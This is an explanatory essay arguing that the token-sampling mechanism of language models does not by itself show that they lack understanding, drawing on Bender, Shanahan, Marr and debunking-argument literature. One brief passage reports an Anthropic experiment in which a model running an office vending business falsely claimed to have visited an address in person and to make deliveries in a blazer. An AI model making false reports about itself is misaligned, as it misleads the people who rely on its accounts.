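# Does the way language models sample text show that they understand nothing?

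## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that computes how a given text might continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and produce an answer piece by piece. The model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A short routine then draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the computation runs again. Many people conclude from this procedure that such a system cannot understand what its words mean. Whether that follows depends on what the procedure involves, and the popular summary of it ("it just predicts the next word") conflates several different facts about these systems.

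### One step of generation

The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary, usually with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer words tend to be split into several, not always where a linguist would divide them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

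Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers learned for that token during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which applies two operations, attention and a feed-forward computation. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the network compares the vector with itself and with the vectors at earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a small example with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", in which the last position puts a weight of 31% on "refund", 44% on "order" and 25% on itself. A real model makes many such comparisons in parallel in every layer. The feed-forward computation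 transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the vector at a given layer an activation. By the last layer, the activation at the final position can carry information about the pouring and the tea as well as the word "the".

From that last vector the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has a learned vector of its own for this purpose, and its score is high when the two vectors line up. (Technically the score is their dot product: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. Some models also add a constant for each token.) Scores can be any numbers at all, positive or negative, so one more operation, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

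pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

In a simplified example, the vocabulary has only three candidates, "cup", "pot" and "sink", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

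| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 0.982 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| pot | 3 | 0.018 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| sink | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to all three scores would not change them. At temperature 1, a gap of two points makes "cup" about seven times as probable as "pot". Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap, which makes "cup" about 55 times as probable as "pot".

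Placed end to end, the temperature-1 probabilities fill a line from 0 to 1, with "cup" covering the stretch up to 0.867, "pot" the stretch from there to 0.984, and "sink" the rest. To draw a token, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.41 gives "cup" and 0.91 gives "pot". It adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until it draws a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. This kind of generation is called autoregressive, because each output becomes part of the next input. In this report, the "sampling description" is the statement that a model computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. It holds for nearly all current chatbots, but not for diffusion language models, which do not produce their tokens in sequence.

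### Where chance comes in

Chance enters this process only when the model draws the next token. Everything before that is arithmetic, and Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same tokens, parameters and numerical conditions always give the same scores.

Changing the temperature setting can remove the random draw. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 reduces the probability of "pot" to about two in a billion. At exactly zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so software usually skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. "Cup" then follows every time. Identical requests to a commercial service can still return different answers at temperature zero, but because of things like how the service groups requests together and rounds its numbers, not because of a random draw. Even ordinary sampling normally uses a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program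 that repeats its whole sequence if someone restarts it from the same seed.

Models sample mainly because greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produces poor text. The text goes flat and falls into loops. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a likely phrase, once in the text, makes its own repetition more likely. Drawing from the full vocabulary, on the other hand, lets in wildly implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the answer has to build on it. Operators therefore tend to trim the list before drawing. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 0.95, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

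All of these choices come after the network has finished its computation for that step. Aboulalaâ describes the random number as "a plain uniform variable carrying no information about language". The drawn token becomes part of the input, so it affects later text only through what the network computes from it. An objection to machine understanding that rests only on random sampling would no longer apply if someone set the temperature to zero, even though the same network would still be producing the text.

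### Pre-training

The scores depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it transforms its vectors. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance.

Pre-training is the long first phase in which engineers adjust the parameters on an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. At each position in a passage the network computes its probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually stands there. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability which that token received. If the passage about the tea goes on with "cup", the network above incurs a penalty of −ln 0.867, or about 0.14. If it goes on with "sink", the penalty is about 4.14. A network that spread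 its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would incur 10.8 everywhere. The average over all N positions is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that stands at position t. The program works out, for every parameter, in which direction a small change would reduce the loss on a batch of text, makes all those small changes at once, and moves to the next batch.

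Suppose that writers who get as far as "poured the tea into the" continue with "cup" 70% of the time. Over many such passages, the average loss is lowest if the network gives "cup" a probability of 0.7. Training to minimise the loss therefore pushes the network's probabilities toward the frequencies with which text continues, and after pre-training it is fair to read them as estimates of those frequencies. Aboulalaâ shows that minimising the loss is exactly maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Aboulalaâ also warns that a high probability marks a sentence as typical, which doesn't mean that it is correct.

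A trained network does more than store a table of counts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. Almost none of these occurs in any corpus, and a table of counts would assign probability zero to all the missing ones. To predict new text well, a network has to apply something learned from passages in the training data to passages that were not there. The loss is higher when the network fails to do this, but it doesn't specify how the network should do it.

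### Post-training

Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. It may well follow a question with three more questions, as a web page might. Developers therefore train it further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of this post-training.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network trains on a small, curated collection of instructions and good responses. For the models discussed here, the loss is the same as in pretraining, so the probabilities at this stage still estimate how text in that collection continues.

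In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers of its own, and training makes the better ones more probable instead of teaching the model to match the next token of an existing text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Millière and Buckner describe it, people first rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give high scores to the kind of answer people preferred, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. (Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the rankings.) In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so people don't have to judge it. The model makes several complete attempts at a problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training shifts probability from the failed attempts to the successful ones.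 This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has produced much of the recent improvement in models that work through a problem at length before answering.

Suppose 40% of the web's answers to a question make the same mistake. A base model with a low loss will give that mistake a probability of about 40%. Training the model against a checker can reduce that probability to nearly zero, even though the web's answers haven't changed. If the model now gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, that number measures how strongly training has disposed the model to produce that answer, not how often people write it.

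In a May 2026 post, *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, the blogger Boris the Brave concludes that after reinforcement learning the model is not predicting any particular token in any meaningful sense, even though it still produces tokens one at a time. A reader commented that people who talk of next-token predictors already know about reinforcement learning. They mean, the reader said, that pre-training still accounts for many of the models' weaknesses, such as skills that are strong where the training data is rich and patchy elsewhere. I think the reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since post-training starts from the pre-trained parameters and keeps much of what they encode.

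But this does not make the probabilities forecasts again. A model can get most of its knowledge from pre-training and still assign its tokens probabilities that don't match any body of text.

### Three descriptions of one system

The term "next-token predictor" can describe how a model's output is sampled, what its training rewarded, or what the trained network computes between input and output. A claim that is true of one of these may be false of another.

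A few lines of code turn the scores into probabilities using softmax and a temperature setting, draw a token, append it to the text, and repeat. Engineers write this code, and it can stay the same from the base model to the finished assistant. They also choose what training rewards, which is first the probability of the actual next token and later a person's preference or a passed check. They fix the network's general form, such as the number of layers and the kind of arithmetic in each, but nobody writes the computation that leads from the incoming tokens to the scores. The parameter values come out of training, and listing 175 billion numbers does not explain what the network does with its input. Researchers have to discover that by testing its behaviour and by examining and altering its activations.

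In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) similarly divide the evidence into what is known before training starts (the architecture, the objective and the data) and what only the trained model can reveal (its behaviour and internal mechanisms). They count the first kind as relevant, since the objective and the data plausibly limit what a network can learn, and there are mathematical proofs that networks of this design cannot solve certain problems without modification or extra steps. But they object to treating the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does.

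A claim about a model's training objective is easily confused with a claim about the trained network. Aboulalaâ writes that no term in the model's objective refers to the world, and that "nothing in it" represents whether a generated statement is correct. "It" could mean the objective or the network. The claim is true of the objective, since the formula for the loss contains only tokens and probabilities. Whether it is true of the network is an empirical question that can't be settled by reading the formula. Boris the Brave gives the example of a textbook sentence that begins "Nine plus nine makes". A network could give "eighteen" a high probability because it has stored that string or because it has some procedure for adding. The loss on that line of text would be the same in either case.

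## The argument from sampling and the premises it needs

The best-known denial that language models understand anything is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper is about other dangers, such as the environmental harm from training and the prejudices in text from the web. But in one much-quoted sentence, it describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilistic information about how the forms combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

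"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases its case against understanding in language models on their test results and training data, not on random sampling. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, so the phrase is easily read as an argument that models mean nothing by their words because they draw them at random. The paper argues that models did well on tests of language comprehension by exploiting accidental cues, which other researchers showed by removing the cues. It adds that the training data contain only linguistic form. Because the data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener, the paper says, the resulting text cannot rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader. On this account, readers supply the meaning themselves, because people tend to take any fluent text as somebody's attempt to tell them something.

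None of this depends on the random draw. The denial also covers BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned to fill gaps in sentences and that researchers used mostly for tasks like classification, not for writing text token by token. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of the paper's authors as connecting the word "stochastic" with stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model on one random batch of text after another.

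Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has kept to this position. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she describes the phrase "stochastic parrots" as one of several attempts to vividly describe what language models do when people use them to synthesise text. She now also calls them synthetic text extruding machines, which she says closely model which bits of words tend to occur together, and she denies ever saying that "AI is a stochastic parrot". In lecture slides, Bender (2026) states that a learner with access only to form learns only "patterns in form". This argument concerns what a model learns from, and it would apply equally to a model that never drew a token at random.

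Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, come closer to arguing from the mechanism. They find nothing in a language model that a machine could understand, since the machine works by applying "a gigantically long equation" to its input, and they write that such models "merely compute (conditioned) probabilities over large multivariate distributions". They also argue that sentences have meaning because speakers intend something by them, and that a written text keeps only a trace of that intention in the arrangement of its symbols, so a model fitted to written text can capture only the arrangement. They compare such a model to an automatic theorem prover, which handles logical relations between formulas, though they know of nobody who thinks it understands them. They also appeal to the philosopher John Searle's claim that computers only manipulate symbols.

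Shorter versions of the argument seem to rely on the mechanism alone. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) collects several. Demszky and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models do not simulate human intelligence but "simply predict the next phrase or sentence". In the same year, Birhane and colleagues called them sequence predictors that stitch strings together according to how likely they are to occur together, and that lack the embodied and relational abilities scientific meaning-making requires. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described a language model as "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that the systems are basically autocomplete. Shevlin calls this way of arguing "justaism", a term taken from Aaronson.

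Marcus also said that these systems have no models of the world. This claim is about what the trained network contains, and it could be false of a system that generates text exactly as he describes.

### Shanahan's narrower claim

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan draws a more cautious conclusion from the same facts. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he advises people to keep reminding themselves how these systems work before applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which country lies to the south of Rwanda. According to Shanahan, the underlying model is really being asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in human text. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation is not the same as knowing that Burundi lies to the south of Rwanda. He concludes that the model on its own, which he calls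 the bare-bones model, has no real knowledge of anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

Shanahan meant that remark only of the bare-bones model, though it reads like a one-line statement of the whole argument from sampling. He explicitly did not claim that a system built on a language model could never literally have beliefs, and he took no position on meaning. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets the wording and rejects the reductionist reading of it. He explains that he did not intend "just" and "really" in a metaphysical sense and that he was asking when it is appropriate to use a word. He had also written that many tasks which demand intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now prefer "cast as".

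Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally applied to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. He therefore arranges systems in a hierarchy, from the bare-bones model through the simple chatbot to systems that take in images, search the web or run code, and finally to systems that control a robot or an avatar. He thinks people need fewer reservations about speaking of belief with each step up.

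Every system in this hierarchy above the bare-bones model can choose its tokens by the same random draw. The bare-bones model, as Shanahan defines it, only returns probabilities. It doesn't sample, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Adding the sampling loop gives the system its behaviour, and on his account this brings it slightly *closer* to the ordinary use of "belief". The simple chatbot lacks contact with the world its words are about. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) adopts Shanahan's description of a language model as a program that continues text, but still calls current models "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

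### The missing premise

Written out, the short argument goes straight from the sampling description to the conclusion that a language model does not understand what its text means. But the conclusion doesn't follow. The description concerns the way a system gets from one token to the next, and it contains nothing about what understanding is or what would prevent it. Someone who wants a valid argument has to add a premise that connects the two:

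1. A language model produces text by computing a probability for each possible next token, drawing one, appending it and repeating.
2. Nothing that produces text in this way understands what the text means.
3. Therefore, a language model does not understand what its text means.

Anyone who accepts 1 and 2 now has to accept 3. Premise 2 has some appeal, because people normally pick a word for its meaning, and leaving the choice to chance seems to be the opposite. The most familiar older examples of the procedure, such as the word suggestions on a phone keyboard, also seem plainly to understand nothing. But premise 2 covers everything that could fit the description, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

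### A person and a die

Suppose a woman has a page that reads "The biopsy was benign, so she felt". Her task is to write down how probable she thinks each possible next word is. She gives "relieved" 80%, "better" 12% and "happy" 6%, and divides the last 2% among everything else. A colleague then rolls a hundred-sided die. Any number from 1 to 80 selects "relieved", 81 to 92 selects "better", and so on. The die comes up 57, so the colleague adds "relieved" to the text and hands back the page. The woman then repeats the task with the longer text.

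This arrangement shows that premise 2 is false. The sampling description fits it at every step, yet the woman understands the text. She gives "relieved" a high probability because she knows what a biopsy is and what a benign result means for the patient, and she would write down very different numbers if the page had "malignant" instead of "benign".

People have done something similar in a laboratory. In "Prediction and Entropy of Printed English" (1951), Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess a text one letter at a time and used the results to estimate how predictable English is. They relied on their knowledge of English to guess, although they named letters instead of giving probabilities, and no die chose the continuation.

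The example does not depend on the woman's memory. A different reader could take over at each word, with only the page to go on, and each would still have to understand the page to give sensible numbers. This answers the objection that the woman remembers what she was thinking at the previous step, whereas a model's probabilities depend only on the text so far.

A better objection is that nobody in this example *says* anything. If the die comes up 100, the patient in the sentence may feel "purple", a word the woman would never have chosen. She didn't intend to tell anyone that the patient felt relieved either. I think this objection is correct, because the die removes the link between the finished sentence and any one person's intention to communicate it. But the woman still understands the words. Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that language models have either communicative intent or understanding,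 and this example shows that a writer can understand the words without intending to communicate the finished sentence.

The example also differs from the popular retort "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?", which Bender includes in her slides. That retort is about whether people ordinarily talk the way language models do. The counterexample doesn't depend on whether they do. It requires only one possible case in which a system fits the sampling description and someone who understands supplies the probabilities. It gives no reason to think that a language model resembles that person.

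In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) makes a more mathematical argument with the same structure about reasoning. Højer treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to every possible context a probability distribution over the next token. On this view, apparent reasoning consists of statistical regularities in the function, which Højer takes to support the claim that language models are pattern matchers and not genuine reasoners.

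Højer also defines what it would take for such a function to respect logic. When two contexts differ only in ways that make no logical difference, their distributions should lie within a small distance ε of each other. The distance is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose that a model answers a puzzle about Alice with "yes" at 0.9 and "no" at 0.1, and the same puzzle about Bob with "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.3. The distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. And when a conclusion y follows from a context x by a rule of logic, the function should satisfy

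κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

where κ(y | x) is the probability that it gives to y after x, and δ is small.

A perfectly logical system, with ε and δ both zero, would still be a Markov kernel, so being a Markov kernel doesn't show that a model fails to reason. Højer's case therefore depends on two other claims, that training does not enforce these conditions and that models violate them in experiments. Both are reasonable to raise, but the experiments tested particular models, mostly in 2024 and 2025, and later models could do better while still being Markov kernels.

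### Two meanings of "just"

The sceptic can reply that the woman with the die does more than sample. She reads the page and thinks about it, and chance comes in only after she has finished, while a language model *just* samples. Whether this reply works depends on what "just" means.

Saying that language models "just sample" can mean that once the probabilities are set, the draw alone determines the token. Language models do just sample in this sense. But so do the woman and her colleague, because once she has written down her numbers, the outcome depends only on the die.

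Even with this harmless claim, we need to be clear about which system we mean. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "LLMs are just next-token predictors" as a misconception with some truth in it. When developers connect a model to tools such as a search engine and feed the results back into its text, the same prediction step can carry out a policy, which is a way of choosing actions based on what has happened so far. The paper points out that this changes the system but leaves the predictor the same.

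"Just" can also mean that nothing lies behind the probabilities except surface statistics: facts about which tokens tend to occur with or after which others, without reference to what the tokens are about. The woman doesn't "just sample" in this sense, because her numbers depend on what she knows about biopsies. If language models do, that is a real difference between her and them, and the sceptic has a new argument:

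1. A language model's probabilities depend on surface statistics and on nothing else.
2. A system whose probabilities depend only on surface statistics does not understand what its text means.
3. Therefore, a language model does not understand what its text means.

This argument is valid, and the woman is no counterexample to it. But it no longer uses the description of sampling. The new premise 1 is about how the trained network arrives at its probabilities, which neither the sampling description nor the training objective determines. The reply from "just" seems convincing mainly because people accept the claim in the sense of "just" that makes it obviously true, then draw a conclusion that needs the other sense.

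Evidence can at least bear on the claim about surface statistics. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notes that *Climbing towards NLU*, the 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller set out their argument about form and meaning, predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models now complete such sums routinely, so that prediction was wrong. But this success doesn't show that they understand addition, or even refute the claim about surface statistics, because a network could have stored such a common sum as a string. Larger sums that are unlikely to occur in the training data are a better test, and examining what the network computes on the way to the answer is better still.

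Premise 2 is more plausible, but not everyone accepts it. The philosopher Anders Søgaard counts the relations of inference between words and sentences as part of meaning and thinks machines can learn them. Landgrebe and Smith reply that in a machine these relations are only syntax, and that calling them semantics is like defining "flying" as moving in the air and then counting jumping up and down as flying. This disagreement is about what meaning is, so facts about how a model generates text won't resolve it.

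### Sampling as evidence

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that sampling is evidence, though not proof, that a model lacks understanding, just as a cough is evidence of a cold.

A fact is evidence for or against a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, or the other way round. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Take a particular chatbot, and let U be the hypothesis that its model understands what its text means. Suppose that someone who knows it is an ordinary autoregressive language model gives U a probability of 0.3. Now this person learns S, that the model samples its tokens. Every model of this kind does so, whether or not it understands, so S has a probability of 1 if U is true and a probability of 1 if U is false. The likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes' rule gives

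P(U | S) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The probability stays where it was. Compare a test that 80% of models with understanding would pass and only 40% of models without it. A pass would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.46, and a failure would lower it to about 0.13. (These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to come by.)

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, make a related point about a real test, the false-belief task. Sally puts something away, Anne moves it while Sally is out of the room, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. A model might answer correctly because it can work out what other people believe, or because the story resembles others in its training data. A model with the general ability should still answer correctly when the details of the story change, while one that relies on shallow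 pattern matching may well fail. Both kinds of model predict tokens, so we can't work out which result to expect from that fact alone.

The sceptic can answer that the calculation starts too late, because a person who begins with 0.3 already knows that the system is a language model and may have chosen such a low number for that reason. On this view, the description matters because it sets the prior.

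Learning that an author samples its tokens can be strong evidence that it doesn't understand what it wrote. Suppose an editor has 1,000 fluent essays, 900 written by people and 100 by language models. Suppose also that all the people understand what they wrote, and that 30 of the model-written essays came from models that understand. If the editor picks an essay without knowing where it came from, the probability that its author understands it is 930/1,000, or 0.93. When the editor learns that the author samples its tokens, the probability drops to 0.3.

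But the 0.3 comes from the assumption about the 30 essays. If none of the models understood, the probability would fall from 0.9 to zero, and if 90 of the essays came from models that understood, it would fall only from 0.99 to 0.9. The editor learns from the information about sampling which group the author belongs to, but not how common understanding is in that group, which is what the sceptic and the defender disagree about.

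Both sides of the debate over whether language models understand anything have arguments that don't depend on how the models sample text. A sceptic can point out that all the undisputed cases of understanding are living creatures that learned language among others. Grzankowski and colleagues start from the idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, that people should apply the same standards to machines as to one another. If a hidden pen-pal seemed to have a coherent view of the world and an interest in the conversation, it would be reasonable to assume that the pen-pal had a mind unless there was some special reason to think otherwise.

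The sceptic can argue more effectively by questioning whether the behaviour that makes people think a model understands is evidence that it does. Suppose that fluent conversation has a probability of 0.9 in a system that understands and only 0.01 in one that doesn't. Then a fluent conversation raises a prior of 0.3 to about 0.97. But if training on an enormous amount of human text would make a system fluent with a probability of 0.9 whether it understood or not, the same conversation leaves the prior at 0.3. The sceptic has then removed a reason for believing that the model understands, without producing any evidence that it doesn't.

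### Four kinds of debunking argument

An argument of this kind is a debunking argument. It gives a causal explanation of behaviour that looks minded, and that explanation removes the reason to posit a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds. A superfluity argument is meant to show that the behaviour can be fully explained without any mental state. An exclusion argument is meant to show that a mental state can't be the explanation, because the system doesn't meet some condition for having one. Each can start from how the model was trained or from how it works now, which makes four kinds in total. The table adapts their examples and adds the premises each one needs.

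| Kind of argument | Example | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Superfluity, from training | A model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence that it is conscious, because it learned from text that contains many such reports. | The explanation from training competes with the explanation from experience, and is better. |
| Superfluity, from mechanism | A model's apparent assertions are no evidence that it has beliefs, because successful next-token prediction fully explains them. | The explanation from next-token prediction competes with the explanation from belief, and is better. |
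| Exclusion, from training | Coherent text is no evidence that a model understands, because understanding comes only from a history of communication in which speakers model each other's intentions. | Understanding requires such a history, and the model's training provides nothing of the kind. |
| Exclusion, from mechanism | A model that avoids moves labelled as painful in a game gives no evidence of pain, because its outputs come from matrix multiplication, a disembodied process. | Only an embodied system can feel pain. |

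The superfluity argument from training is strongest for reports of experience. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the two explanations plausibly compete here, and Shevlin reaches a similar view. Human writing is full of talk about feelings, so a model trained on it would talk about feelings whether or not it had any, and it would be something of a coincidence if the reports were also true. Models do make false reports about themselves. In an experiment at Anthropic, which develops Claude, a copy of the model ran a vending business in the office. It wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie.

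With reasoning, the two explanations need not compete. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself count as a logical reasoning task. A network might fail to learn to reason from such examples, but its training on prediction is no reason to assume that it failed. Understanding seems more like reasoning than like experience in this respect. Keeping track of the details of a biopsy in a story helps with predicting how the story continues, whereas it is hard to see how feeling pain would help with predicting the word "pain".

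Even if the explanations compete, the sceptic has to show that the non-mental one is better. The usual reason given is that it is simpler, because it does without beliefs or understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" applies equally to a model's successes and mistakes, and only after the fact. Saying that a model grasps other people's beliefs is a less economical explanation, but it makes predictions about tasks nobody has tried yet, so it can turn out to be wrong. For the superfluity argument from mechanism, one must first ask whether descriptions at different levels compete at all.

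Grzankowski and colleagues find the exclusion argument from training in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They doubt both parts of its extra premise. A model that learns from human text, and then from human ratings of its answers, may well learn to represent what its readers believe and want. A sceptic would have to show that the network contains no such representations. It is also far from settled that understanding requires one particular kind of history.

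Bender, Gebru and colleagues anticipated one reply of this sort. They acknowledge that developers can build a model into a larger system that steers its output towards certain styles or topics, but they deny that this amounts to communicative intent. Their proposed test is whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That is a sensible test for whether a system is making assertions. But a reader can understand a sentence without being accountable for it, so it is less clear how the test bears on understanding.

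The strict argument from sampling is an exclusion argument from mechanism, so it needs a condition that understanding requires and that every system that samples its tokens fails to meet. In the example about pain, the condition is having a body, and scientists dispute whether experience requires one. For understanding, the condition can't be choosing words without a random draw, because the woman with the die understands and doesn't meet it. Landgrebe and Smith propose at least a serious candidate, the ability to intend something by one's words. Their case for it rests on a theory of meaning, and would be no stronger or weaker if the model always took the most probable token.

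## Whether a mechanical description excludes a mental one

Someone who had a language model's parameters, the text so far and the random number used for sampling could work out the next token by hand. For a model of GPT-3's size this takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so at one multiplication a second each new token would take more than five thousand years. No step of the calculation would use the concept of understanding. In this sense a mechanical description of the model is complete, and sceptics often conclude that there is nothing left for a mental description to explain.

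The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in the *New Yorker* that ChatGPT "just cranks out words one at a time", and that people can be less impressed by it now that they know how it works. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use his essay to illustrate what they call the "Just an X" sceptic, who adds a belittling word to a correct technical description of a system.

### Marr's three levels

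The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that almost any complex system that processes information can be usefully described at three levels. The computational level describes the task, including what goes in and what should come out. Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) adds to this level the mathematics that can express the goal. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations that lead from input to output. The implementation level describes the physical parts or software that carry out those steps.

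*Three frameworks for AI mentality* applies the scheme to the human sense of temperature. The task is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The nervous system does this by comparing the firing rates of two overlapping populations of sensors, one sensitive to warmth and one to cold, which gives it a continuous estimate of skin temperature. The physical parts are nerve cells in the skin, whose signals travel through the spinal cord and the thalamus to the cortex. A physiologist who traced all these signals would have found out how people tell hot from cold, and would not have shown that they can't.

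Shevlin argues against what he calls the architectural redundancy argument, the claim that a complete algorithmic description makes a mental one unnecessary. He places next-token prediction at the computational level and matrix multiplication at the algorithmic level, and argues that neither description has much bearing on whether a psychological description is also true.

But Marr's scheme gives defenders of machine understanding only limited support. As Shevlin notes, it has no psychological level, because Marr was mainly interested in subsystems such as vision. Three descriptions of a system can be compatible without a fourth, in terms of beliefs or understanding, being true of it. A washing machine, for example, has a task, a program and a motor, but it doesn't understand anything.

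It is also unclear which level "next-token prediction" belongs to. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, treats it as a description of the lowest layer, comparable to electrical signals in nerves, whereas Shevlin treats it as the task. One source of confusion is that researchers have applied Marr's levels to both the learning process and the trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier work applied them to the learning process, so "algorithm" meant the procedure that trains the network. Researchers can now also ask what algorithm the trained network carries out.

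The sampling description leaves out almost all of that second algorithm, so a sceptic who wants a complete description needs the arithmetic, including every parameter value. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that not everyone accepts Marr's taxonomy and that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. But Shevlin's argument requires only that one true description not rule out another, however many levels there are.

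### From "X" to "just X"

Millière and Buckner call the sceptic's mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". The mistake is to argue that a system can't model a cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be explained in less abstract, more deflationary terms. By the same reasoning, they point out, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

They accept such an argument only if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described inherently lacks the capacity in question. Some arguments meet this condition. Suppose that a model can take in at most 8,000 tokens and that a detective novel reveals the butler's limp 50,000 tokens before the end. The model can't use that clue when it names the murderer unless some tool brings the passage back into the input. This argument is sound because the description of the mechanism includes the limit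 that causes the incapacity.

The claim that a language model "only multiplies matrices" is incomplete, because the model also applies simple nonlinear functions between the multiplications, such as the exponentials in attention. Without these functions, several matrix multiplications in a row would be equivalent to a single one, which can't even compute "one or the other but not both". The nonlinear functions remove that limit, and nobody has shown that no arrangement of such operations could amount to understanding.

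Cappelen and Dever make the same point about the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. Nobody concludes that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is dyed linen and cotton, or that a van Gogh is not a work of art because it is pigment in oil.

These examples are persuasive because people already know that the bill has value. Nobody can be as confident that a language model understands, so the examples show that the inference is bad, but not that a model is more than its arithmetic. The bill's value depends on who printed it and on what other people will give for it. A perfect forgery could have the same fibres, so even a complete description of the paper doesn't settle whether the bill has value. If understanding similarly depends on a system's history or its relations to other things, a complete description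 of the system's arithmetic wouldn't settle whether it understands.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a more careful sceptic, who adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody knows how to establish that premise, and then ask what "everything" includes. If it includes understanding questions and answering them, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that there is no understanding to explain.

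Their second reply is too quick. A sceptic can avoid begging the question by describing what needs explaining in terms that both sides accept, namely which tokens the model produces after which inputs. The arithmetic fully accounts for that. But the sceptic still has to show that an explanation in terms of understanding is a rival to the arithmetical one.

### Simple objectives

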